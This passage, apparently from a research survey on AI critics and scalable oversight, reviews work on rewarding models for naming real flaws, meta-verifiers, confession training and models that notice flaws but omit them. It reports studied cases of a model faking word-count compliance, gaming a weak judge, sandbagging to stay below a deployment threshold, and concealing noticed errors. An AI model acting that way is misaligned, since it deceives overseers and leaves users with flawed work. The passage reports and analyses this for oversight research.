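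These comparisons did not include revisions made without a critique, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the critique and how much from a second attempt. Jin and colleagues did show that the choice of critique matters. They used a critique of one answer to revise all 16 answers to the same question. Accuracy on GPQA was 92.4% when the chosen critique had turned a wrong answer right and 83.3% when it had turned a right answer wrong.

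The better critique must have contained something useful, but it can't always have described the flaw in the answer being revised, because it was written about a different answer. It may have helped because several answers shared a flaw, or because it pointed to a better way of solving the problem. To choose these critiques, the researchers also needed the correct answers, which an overseer would not have.

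For training, Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if the refinement that followed was correct and the critique itself was relevant and useful for revising the answer. They added the second check because a correct refinement can follow a critique that is vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement. That check would probably remove the complaint about sales tax in the jacket example. It might not remove a general suggestion to check how the discounts combine, because the method accepts critiques that give a correct direction without identifying a specific flaw.

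The stronger model then learned to answer as it would have after reading the critique, but without seeing one. The paper reports that the model's answers improved over successive rounds of training. The trained model writes no critique, so an overseer gets a better answer but no explanation of what was wrong with the old one. The method tests whether criticism can improve answers but does not compare the flaws a model detects with those it explains.

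Some results from *Critique-RL* suggest how much a generator may do by itself. In one test, the generator, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, answered questions from TheoremQA, which covers university-level mathematics, science and finance. Its accuracy rose from 21.6% on its first answers to 29.8% after it read critiques from a critic that had only been fine-tuned.

That critic's verdicts were right only 24.4% of the time, barely more than the 21.6% it would have scored by approving every answer. If it approved nearly all the right answers, it correctly rejected only about 3% of all answers. Yet accuracy rose by 8 points, so most of the new right answers would have followed a critique that called the old answer correct. This is an inference, because the paper does not break down the verdicts for this test.

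Full training with both rewards raised verdict accuracy on the same questions to 51.1%, but accuracy after revision rose only to 30.4%. The improved verdict accuracy was still below the 78.4% that a critic would get by rejecting everything. With a 72-billion-parameter generator that did not use long reasoning, the fine-tuned critic added about a quarter of a point and the fully trained one about 2 points. The same critic can therefore appear helpful or almost useless depending on what the generator does with a second attempt.

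A fairer test of the critic would compare how often a generator fixes its wrong answers after reading a critique with how often it fixes the same answers after a generic message such as "Check your work". If the generic message fixes 40% of them and the critiques fix 55%, only the extra 15 points can count as evidence that the critiques contained useful information. Even those points could come from critiques that suggest a better method without naming the flaw. Ruling that out requires checking the flaw each critique names, either against a known error or with another judge.

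## Rewarding critics for naming flaws that are really there

The flaws a critic names most need checking when a program can't mark the work, as with mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final number to compare with a known answer, and an argument for a true statement can still contain a fatal gap. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), of the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a model to verify proofs and found a loophole in the obvious reward.

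Their verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any issues it finds, and then gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof;
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details;
- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or critical gaps.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs on the same scale. If s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, the verifier earned

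score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

as long as its output followed the required format. This is a graded version of the verdict reward, and it ignores the list of issues in the same way. A verifier that gave a flawed proof the correct score would earn the full reward even if it had made up every flaw on its list.

### Adding a meta-verifier to the reward

Shao and colleagues' remedy was a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the listed flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They added it in four steps:

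1. Experts read analyses written by the first verifier and rated each one 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The researchers trained the meta-verifier to find problems in an analysis and predict the expert's rating.
3. They multiplied the verifier's score reward by the meta-verifier's rating.
4. They trained the verifier again with the combined reward. It also practiced on the expert-rated analyses, so the finished model could do both jobs.

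An analysis gets a rating of 0 if none of the flaws it lists hold up and 0.5 if only some do. If they all hold up, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it is badly expressed or its score doesn't fit those flaws. The table shows the rewards for five possible analyses of a proof with a fatal error, assuming the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Analysis | Score given | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Combined reward |
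|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the fatal error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented fatal error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names only a real but minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports no flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rating of 1 in the last row follows the meta-verifier's instructions, which tell it to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. The meta-verifier therefore catches false critiques but not missed flaws. Only the score reward trains the verifier to look for flaws.

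Multiplying the two rewards could also teach a verifier to ignore suspected errors it can't explain. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to a proof having a fatal error it can't find, and 30% to the proof being perfect. With the score reward alone, it would earn 0.7 on average for rejecting the proof and 0.3 for approving it. With the combined reward, it would earn nothing for rejecting the proof with an invented reason, but still 0.3 on average for approving it. Training could therefore close the gap between detecting and explaining flaws, but if the verifier often ignored such errors, its scores would become less accurate.

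Rewarding critics for naming real flaws raised the average quality of their analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while the accuracy of their scores stayed the same. This is one of the clearest signs in the literature of explanation catching up with detection.

The evidence has three weaknesses. The quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. The average also seems to include analyses that reported no flaws, which get high ratings almost automatically. If half the analyses reported no flaws and were all rated 1, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92, a larger improvement but from a much lower starting point. Finally, Shao and colleagues did not report how many real flaws the analyses missed.

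### Matching each error to an expert's list

Critiques can be checked more strictly against an expert's list of errors, which shows what a critic missed as well as what it made up. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts read each proof in full and marked the first fatal error, which breaks the argument, and any recoverable errors before it, which a small correction would fix.

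One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves with a given area. It shows that any shortest curve must be a circle, then concludes that the circle is the shortest. The expert marked this as fatal because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. An earlier step mixes up two sign conventions, which the expert marked as recoverable. A model that rejected the proof only because of the signs would reach the right verdict and name a real flaw, but it would miss the fatal one.

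Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares each critique with the expert's notes. A claimed error counts as a match only if it meets three conditions:

- it points to a step the expert marked as wrong;
- its reason is essentially the same as the expert's;
- the text of the proof supports it.

The comparison ignores missed errors that come after the first fatal one. It then gives the critique one of four scores:

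| Score | Result for a flawed proof |
|---|---|
| 1 | Right verdict, all the relevant errors, and no significant false claims |
| 0.75 | Right verdict and the fatal error, but some recoverable errors missed or a few minor false claims |
| 0.5 | Right verdict, but the fatal error missed or important false claims |
| 0 | Wrong verdict |

If a proof has only recoverable errors, the middle two scores depend on how many of those errors the critique finds. A critique of a sound proof scores 1 if its verdict is right.

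Kong and colleagues scored 11 model configurations on their verdicts alone and then with these rules. These are some of the results for flawed proofs, out of 100:

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3 | 55.1 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 14.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 39.1 | 9.9 |
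| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 2.9 |

The average difference across all 11 was 12.3 points. This understates how often the explanations fell short, because a correct rejection loses at most 0.5 out of 1, even if its explanation is completely wrong. For GPT-5.5 to lose 18.2 points, at least 36 of its 73 correct rejections per 100 flawed proofs must have fallen short of a full match, though some of these may have missed only a minor error.

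Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer of the flawed proofs, but when it did reject one, its reasons usually matched the expert's. The small gap between its two scores therefore doesn't show that it is a better critic, since a model can have a small gap because it detects few flaws.

### Training with the matched scores

Kong and colleagues also used the four scores as a reward. They trained one version of Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, with a reward for correct verdicts and another with the matched scores. They tested both on 94 proofs held out from training.

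| Training | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Verdict reward | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Matched reward | 66.1% | 72.1% |

Most of the improvement on flawed proofs came from the verdict reward, which also made the model reject more sound ones. The matched reward added almost five points, or fewer than five proofs in a test of this size. These figures suggest that rewarding good explanations can improve detection, but because they measure only verdicts, they don't show whether the explanations improved, or improved faster than the verdicts.

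The finished system rejected 85.0% of the flawed proofs and accepted 79.4% of the sound ones. It had more training data, and it accepted a proof only if the proof passed eight separate checks. Its instructions can also include a reference solution, which an overseer checking a new result would not have.

The matched reward penalizes invented flaws less than DeepSeek's does. A critic that rejects a flawed proof for a made-up reason still earns 0.5, whereas DeepSeek's combined reward would be 0. The half credit still encourages the critic to report suspicions it can't explain, but it also rewards false critiques.

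Developers face a similar choice when they base rewards on human critiques outside mathematics. In their work on natural language feedback, Wang and colleagues compared several ways of scoring a critique against a human one. The most accurate was recall of the human's points, which agreed with the hand labels on 94% of their examples when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the comparison. They didn't train with it, however, because it tended to cause reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. They used the F1 score instead, which also accounts for precision, so a critic gains less by making more complaints.

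Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict this score for comparisons without them. The predictions became less reliable as training changed the critic's writing, so they had to keep retraining the predictor alongside the critic. They report results about as good as using human critiques throughout.

### Rewarding a model for admitting its own faults

A model may have an incentive to leave out flaws in its own work, since admitting them could lower its reward. Shao and colleagues trained a model to write proofs and found that when they asked it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws.

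They therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score reward × meta-verifier's rating for the self-assessment)

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model correctly describes it as flawed and 0 if the model presents it as correct. The verifier grades the proof separately from the self-assessment, so the model loses nothing by admitting an error. After training, the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs for contest problems it could not fully solve.

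NVIDIA researchers borrowed much of this design for a system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*). They used meta-verification only to build training data. Of the 414,890 examples they used to fine-tune one version of their model, 52,016 were assessments of other analyses. For the version they trained by reinforcement learning, they set the weight on the self-assessment reward to zero. Their results therefore don't show whether a reward for naming real flaws would have helped.

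OpenAI went further in separating the two rewards. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a second output called a confession. The confession lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer.

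In one example, a user asked for a letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence to make it look as if it had complied. It labeled the opening sentence "(12)", though it has 11 words. In its confession, the model said it had failed to meet the requirement and pointed to this sentence, which readers can check by counting the words.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect this reward to favor honesty even if the judge can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward on the task. In the confession, a lie might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but an honest admission earns more if the judge can confirm it more than 50% of the time. That should be easy, because the model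 can show how it tricked the tests.

OpenAI tested this idea by training both the answer and the confession with a weak judge that was poor at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge with false word counts, and the judge became less accurate at spotting bad answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all its failures. The judge could apparently confirm a violation once the model confessed it. Word counts are unusually easy to check, so the result may not extend to subtler faults.

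Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, for instance, it would have concealed or missed 11% of its violations.

### Where confessions still fail

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, somewhat improved round of training. A separate model sorted the confessions by how they described the bad behavior being tested. When the behavior had occurred, the trained model was much more likely to say so and to name the instruction it had broken. Before training, it more often said it was unsure whether the behavior had happened. When the behavior had not occurred, training made little difference.

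This is close to the change critique training aims for, from a vague doubt to a specific admission. But the researchers did not separately measure whether the model could detect the behavior, so training may have brought out an ability to detect it that the model already had, or it may have improved that ability.

Results became worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In many of the failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline. Still, the cases show that a confession can describe what a model did but leave out its reason, which matters most to an overseer.

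OpenAI attributes almost all the other missed violations to real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. If so, the model mostly failed to detect the remaining violations, and a reward for honesty can't fix that directly. Barak and colleagues also warn that confessions may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, because they have a fixed structure.

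Even with separate rewards, confession training changes the same weights that produce ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this could in theory make those answers worse. It instead puts honest reporting in a small set of extra weights that stay switched off while the main model answers.

### Who checks the meta-verifier?

If a verifier can invent flaws, a meta-verifier can wrongly accept them, and a third model checking the meta-verifier could make the same mistake. In DeepSeek's system, this regress at first ended with people, because experts had rated the analyses that the meta-verifier learned from. Later, Shao and colleagues automated the labeling of new proofs:

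1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes several assessments, and the majority decides whether the flaw is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the proof gets a score of 1. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

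In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling completely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they give no figures.

They defend it by arguing that checking a named flaw is easier than finding one. Barak and colleagues make the same argument about checking an admitted fault. If the argument is right, each level of checking is easier than the one below, and a fairly weak judge can supervise a stronger critic.

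Tests of meta-verifiers support this approach mainly when the judge already has an expert's answer, which doesn't exist for a flaw nobody has found yet. Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, but it had the experts' own notes to compare critiques with. The models that Wang and colleagues tested also judged critiques much better when they had a human critique for comparison. Even the small GPT-4o mini improved from 27% to 73%.

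*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested the argument with 32 university graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered a question directly. Others first read two people's answers, then wrote a critique with their own answer, and a third group read two such critiques as well as the original answers. On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose across these three conditions from 66.3% to 82.5% to 90.6%, while the time each person took changed little.

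However, someone reading two critiques benefits from the work of four other people, so Wen and colleagues also took majority votes that used about the same total effort. In mathematics, a vote among answers was right 81.8% of the time and a vote among critiques 86.6%, so judging the critiques still had an advantage. On three of the other four sets, judging the critiques beat a vote among critiques by less than one question or not at all.

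The results were less consistent when people judged critiques written by AI models. In three of four experiments, people were less accurate at the third level, where they read critiques of critiques, than at the second. When models did all the judging, further levels of critique usually did not improve on their first answers. On difficult questions, when Qwen2.5 14B saw one right and one wrong response, its critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% and 52.3% at the next two levels. These experiments measured only whether the final answer was right, so a participant could have accepted a false critique and still scored well.

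Different models can also miss the same flaws. At the 2026 Olympiad, both NVIDIA's verifiers and a jury of three models from other companies estimated the system's score at about 32 points. The official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which both groups of models gave too much credit.

In a later test on 30 other problems, Moshkov and colleagues examined 25 proofs that their system had accepted. The outside jury gave 23 of them full marks and one a 0. The proof that scored 0 relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample disproved its result. Yet three versions of NVIDIA's model had each judged it eight times and given it full marks every time.

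A meta-verifier would not have helped with this proof, because it can only check flaws that a verifier reports. If no analysis identified a proof's flaw, DeepSeek's labeling procedure would give the proof a score of 1, and the next verifier would be trained on that label.

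## Flaws a model notices but does not mention, and whether asking helps

People and meta-verifiers can check only the flaws that a model reports. A model may notice a flaw while working on something else and leave it out of its response. The simulated court judges did something like this when they avoided a planted error without correcting it. Confession training is meant to reward models for disclosing such things. Reasoning models write out their working before they respond, so researchers can compare the two texts and see some of the omissions.

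### Flaws in the reasoning that the response leaves out

*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models would point out flaws in the questions they were given. Most of the questions combined text with images. In one, the user asks about a structure at the base of the skull, but the attached picture is a geometric diagram. GPT-5.2 gave a confident answer anyway, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the mismatch and asked for clarification.

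The researchers took questions in nine subjects from existing collections and had language models add the flaws. Other models and then graduate students checked the results and narrowed about 12,000 candidates to 3,146.

| Type of flaw | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear expression | It is unclear which part of the image the question refers to | 584 |
| Contradiction | The text and the image disagree about a fact | 862 |
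| Missing information | Someone has removed the image or blurred the part that matters | 1,405 |
| Unanswerable question | The user asks for a prediction of something nobody can know | 295 |

The prompts never hinted that anything might be wrong. Three models judged each response by majority vote, and a flaw counted as detected only if the response explicitly said there was a problem with the question. A model that corrected a mistake without saying so got no credit, so a low score can mean that the model noticed flaws but didn't mention them. On a sample of 180 questions, the judges agreed with people 88% of the time about whether a response had detected the flaw.

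On average, the models mentioned only 33.2% of the flaws. They mentioned 71.4% of the unanswerable questions but only 12.4% of the contradictions between two images. When they mentioned a flaw, they usually explained it fairly well, scoring an average of 1.45 out of 2 for diagnosis. GPT-5.1 scored 1.79 for diagnosis but mentioned only 31.7% of the flaws.

For five reasoning models, Li and colleagues applied the same test to the reasoning and the response separately.

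| Model | Flaws pointed out in reasoning | Flaws pointed out in response | Share of flaws found in reasoning that the response omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 32% | 37% |
| GLM-4.6V | 42% | 16% | 63% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 44% | 15% | 68% |
| Average | 47% | 28% | 46% |

The average difference is 19 percentage points, and the models left out of their responses nearly half of the flaws they noticed while reasoning. They noticed similar numbers of flaws but mentioned very different numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses mentioned more than twice as many flaws as Doubao's, and most of that difference comes from flaws that Doubao noticed but left out.

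A model's reasoning does not record everything it detects either. The judges found that Claude's reasoning identified flaws in 51% of the questions. If its responses kept 72% of these, they would have pointed out flaws in about 37% of all questions, but they did so in 40%. In the other 3% or so, the response mentioned a flaw that the judges had not found in the reasoning.

This gap differs from the one Saunders and colleagues measured. Their discriminator gave only a score, so nobody knew whether an explanation existed. Here the model has already described the flaw in its reasoning. When both the reasoning and the response mentioned the flaw, the response's diagnosis was slightly worse, by 0.20 points out of 2. An overseer who can read the reasoning can recover the omitted flaws without a better critic, but many users never see the reasoning.

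Li and colleagues attribute the omissions to models prioritizing compliance with the request over the problem they found. That is plausible, since every user had asked for an answer rather than a critique. But the counts alone can't establish the cause, because a model may also have raised an objection, reconsidered it and wrongly decided that it didn't matter.

More reasoning seems to reduce the omissions. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 120 of the flawed questions at different levels of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, detection rose from 47.7% to 53.7% in the reasoning and from 39.3% to 46.7% in the response. The share of flaws that the response dropped fell from 27% to 19%. Allowing longer outputs at high effort made no consistent difference.

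A response that mentions one flaw may still omit another. In a small test of 50 questions with two flaws each, three models from the Qwen3-VL family pointed out at least one problem in about three quarters of the questions. The best model pointed out both types of flaw in only 27%. The test covered only the responses, so the models may not have noticed the second flaw at all.

### Errors that a model corrects without comment

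Even a model's reasoning may contain no sign that the model noticed an error. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter model used this sum in its reasoning and got $20. Its final answer then used 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct total of $18. The model's output never identified the earlier sum as wrong.

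On school-level problems from GSM8K, the three DeepSeek models corrected the mistake without comment in 55% to 77% of cases and openly in their reasoning in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7% of cases and without comment in 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues call this a hidden critique ability. One of the two other explanations they considered was that the models had memorized the answers, since GSM8K is public. To test this, they had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new names and numbers, and the models still made silent corrections at rates between 49% and 72%.

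The other explanation was that the models ignored their reasoning and solved the problem again. To test this, the researchers hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning. The DeepSeek models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases. This doesn't fully rule out a fresh solution. In the example, the faulty reasoning includes the facts that Janet eats three eggs and uses four more, so a model could add the numbers again without noticing that the first sum was wrong. Most of the models also recovered more often when the reasoning stopped right after the mistake, which is consistent with redoing the sum.

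Natural errors gave much less sign of a hidden ability. When the researchers inserted no errors, the models reached a right answer after wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of GSM8K problems. The models rarely reasoned wrongly on these problems, but when they did, the final answer was still right roughly 5% to 11% of the time, far less often than with inserted errors. An inserted error can involve a sum the model can usually do, such as 3 + 4, whereas its own mistakes are more likely to involve something it finds hard.

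### Steering a model towards criticism

Phan and colleagues then looked for the silent corrections in the models' internal activity. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. The researchers took 1,000 GSM8K problems and compared two runs of each, one with correct reasoning and one with an inserted error. Both runs ended with the right answer. They averaged the activations over the final answer in each run and then took the difference:

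critique vector = average of (activations after wrong reasoning − activations after right reasoning)

The result is a direction in activation space. A simple classifier could separate the two kinds of run almost perfectly. The words most strongly associated with the direction included "Wait", "Nope", "wrongly" and "however".

The direction might reflect bad reasoning itself rather than its correction. The researchers checked this with runs that contained an inserted error and ended with a wrong answer. In the main test, their classifier labeled 64% to 68% of these runs as successful corrections, compared with about 99% or more of the runs that were successfully corrected. They regard the lower figures as close to chance. But a classifier that responded only to successful correction should have rejected nearly all the failed runs, so this one was probably responding partly to the bad reasoning.

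A new classifier trained to separate corrected from uncorrected runs did well. Both kinds of run contained bad reasoning, so the presence of bad reasoning could not explain the result. However, the corrected runs ended with right answers and the uncorrected runs with wrong ones, and the classifier may have picked up on that difference.

Steering provides a more direct test. It adds a multiple of the direction to the activations at one layer while the model writes:

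steered activations = ordinary activations + α × critique vector

A positive α should make the model more critical and a negative one less so. The table shows accuracy on ProcessBench, which gives the model mathematical solutions and asks it for the number of the first wrong step in each, or to report that there is none.

| Model | α = −1 | No steering | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | 78.7% | 81.2% |
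| DeepSeek, 8 billion | 39.0% | 40.5% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek, 14 billion | 70.5% | 72.1% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek, 32 billion | 73.0% | 75.7% | 77.9% |

The changes were small but had the expected sign for every model. Adding the model's internal representation of the word "wrong" had weaker and less consistent effects, so the steering direction does more than evoke that word. Positive steering improved error detection on flawed solutions by about 5%. It sometimes also made Qwen3-4B reject correct solutions, though the researchers considered this loss minor.

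Steering affected final answers more when the reasoning contained an inserted mistake. Qwen3-4B got 77% of these GSM8K problems right without steering, nearly 90% with positive steering and slightly over 50% with negative steering. On ordinary problems the gains were modest. Qwen3-4B rose from 57.7% to 62.9% on GSM8K, but the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 71.3% to 70.3%.

Steering can evidently change which step a model marks as wrong and whether its final answer is right. Its effect on stated critiques is much less certain, because the scores covered only step numbers and answers, and the evidence about explanations comes from examples. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter model checked the line 7 + 2 + 20 = 30 and accepted it when unsteered, but with positive steering it wrote that the sum was 29.

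In another example, a man earns $30 a day and works "an entire week", but the solution counts only five days of pay. The steered model objected that a week has seven days, while the ordinary model accepted five. The steered model's critiques in both examples are specific and easy to check. Comparing how often steering produced such explanations with how many extra errors it detected would show whether the gap had narrowed.

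### Errors in a model's own text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model is less likely to correct an error when the error appears in its own writing. It puts the same wrong text either in the user's message, which the model answers, or at the start of the model's own response, which the model continues.

In one of his examples, the user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model objected and gave the correct answer. When the same claim appeared in the model's own response, the model ended the response without correcting it.

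Tsui's measure of the difference is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text)

Suppose a model reaches the right final answer in 80% of cases when the errors are in a user's text, and in 28% when the same errors are in its own. Its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open, non-reasoning models. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to mistakes in longer mathematical solutions. Two commercial models had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

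The error is the same in both conditions, so a lack of mathematical knowledge can't explain the difference. But the conditions differ in where the model starts writing as well as in whose error it is. A model replying to a user begins a new turn, where it is normal to open with an objection, while a model continuing its own text starts in the middle of a response. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate these two factors.

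Changing the model's role helped much less with mistakes the models had really made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as someone else's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to catch the rest in either role. Together with the low recovery from natural errors in the steering study, this suggests that inserted errors, which are often ones the model would not have made, make its unused ability look much larger than it is in practice.

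Still, a very small prompt can help a model recover from some mistakes. Tsui added "Wait" after the wrong text in the model's response, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average and raised accuracy by 156% relative to its starting level. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

He traces the effect to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical example contained no words of this kind. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example. Training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%.

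Adding "Wait" mildly signals to a model that something is wrong. Phan and colleagues tried the same cue after the errors they inserted, and on GSM8K it seems to have turned many silent corrections into open ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, silent corrections fell from 74% to 30%, which they attribute to the model fixing the error in its reasoning instead. On a harder set of problems, silent corrections became slightly more frequent.

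The cue did not always produce an explanation. In the problem about Janet's eggs, the model responded to "Wait" by writing that something didn't seem right. It then checked its work, again used six eggs instead of seven, and confirmed the wrong total of $20. Its final answer gave the correct total, $18, but it never identified the mistake.

*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in models that judge their own reasoning about audio recordings. The study collected 3,872 pieces of reasoning from six models, marked each step as right or wrong, and had 11 models judge the steps. Six of the 11 judged their own reasoning as well as that of others, and four of those six did worse on their own. The effect was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the best open models at the task overall.

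The researchers call this self-blindness and suggest that a model's mistakes in answering and in judging may share a cause. If a model mishears a word, it may mishear it again when checking. However, strong models' reasoning may also contain subtler errors that are harder for any judge to find. Tsui's design avoids that problem by keeping the text the same.

### Prompts that ask for flaws

The most obvious approach is to ask the model whether an answer has a flaw and what it is. Pointing out a problem then no longer conflicts with giving the user what they asked for, which removes one reason a model might not mention it. But asking doesn't guarantee an explanation. The models in FindTheFlaws had to describe any error they found, and they still called many more solutions flawed than they could explain.

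A direct request can also fail because the model does a different task. When Phan and colleagues asked for the first wrong step in a solution, strong reasoning models often solved the problem themselves instead. For one of their two test collections, the researchers had to tell the models not to solve the problem.

Examples can help by showing a model what counts as a flaw. Zhao and colleagues compared the same audio critics with and without examples in the prompt. Each score below is the mean of three tests: finding wrong steps, finding particular types of error, and using the verdicts to choose between answers.

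| Critic | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 38.1 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 44.5 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 47.3 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 43.5 | 34.5 |
| Random guessing | 37.2 | 37.2 |

Examples helped eight of the 11 critics and hurt three. Without them, Gemma 4 E4B was hardly better than guessing, so testing it only with a plain instruction would have badly underestimated it. Qwen2-Audio-7B did worse with examples, scoring below chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may distract weaker models.

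The benchmark has detailed rules about what makes a step wrong. For instance, a step that follows an earlier mistake counts as wrong only if it accepts that mistake as fact or builds on it. The examples may have taught the stronger critics how to apply these rules without helping them notice more errors. The examples also affected only verdicts, because the critics did not have to explain the faults they marked. If examples improved verdicts but left explanations unchanged, the gap between detecting and explaining would grow.

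### Supplying the criterion

A prompt can go further and tell the model exactly what to look for. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DistressBench*, using simulated conversations in which a user describes a crisis involving suicide or self-harm. For each conversation, clinicians wrote a list of criteria, such as pointing the user to a suitable crisis service, and wrote a reply that met them. Three models judged whether replies from 25 AI systems met the same criteria.

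The researchers then returned to replies that had failed a criterion. They paired each with the clinician's reply, which met it, and put two questions to the model that had written the failed reply:

1. Which of these is the better message to send, and what does it do differently?
2. Which of them satisfies this criterion?

The model wasn't told which reply was its own, and it saw the criterion only for the second question. The test covered 22 models and 3,922 failed criteria, each weighted by the importance the clinicians had given it.

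Models that saw the criterion rarely failed to identify the reply that satisfied it. Such failures accounted for only 4.1% of the weight the models had lost. Another 85.0% of the lost weight came from cases where the model identified the right reply but had not chosen it as the better message. Showing a model the criterion can therefore bring out a judgement that an open question does not.

Much of that 85% may come from disagreement about what a good reply contains. When the missing behavior concerned practical help, such as contacting a crisis service, 39.4% of the models' explanations argued that leaving it out was right. An overseer who asked these models for flaws would probably not be told about the omission, because the models didn't classify it as a flaw. Rein and colleagues say their test can't determine whose judgement is clinically correct.

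The models' preferences also depended on how the alternative was written. They chose the clinician's reply over their own as the better message only 10.4% of the time, but chose another model's reply that also met the criterion 34.0% of the time. They also chose longer alternatives more often, although they still preferred their own reply in 92.8% of pairs of similar length.

Supplying a criterion helps a model find only the flaws that people can anticipate and list. It doesn't help with an unfamiliar bug or a hidden gap in a proof, because someone has to know in advance what the answer might lack, and by then they have done much of the critic's work.

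Rein and colleagues also tested whether a model that had identified a flaw itself could then write a reply without it. They chose 300 conversations in which the model preferred the clinician's reply and, before seeing any criterion, named the behavior missing from the other reply. They gave the model its own explanation and asked it to write the reply it would now send. The new reply met the criterion that the other reply had failed only 53.2% of the time.

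These were favorable cases, since the models seldom preferred the clinician's reply at all. Detection and explanation had both succeeded, yet almost half of the repairs failed. This shows a risk in rewarding critics when their critiques lead to successful repairs. A critic that correctly named the missing behavior here would have gone unrewarded nearly half the time because the model's rewrite failed.

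### The cost of being told to find a flaw

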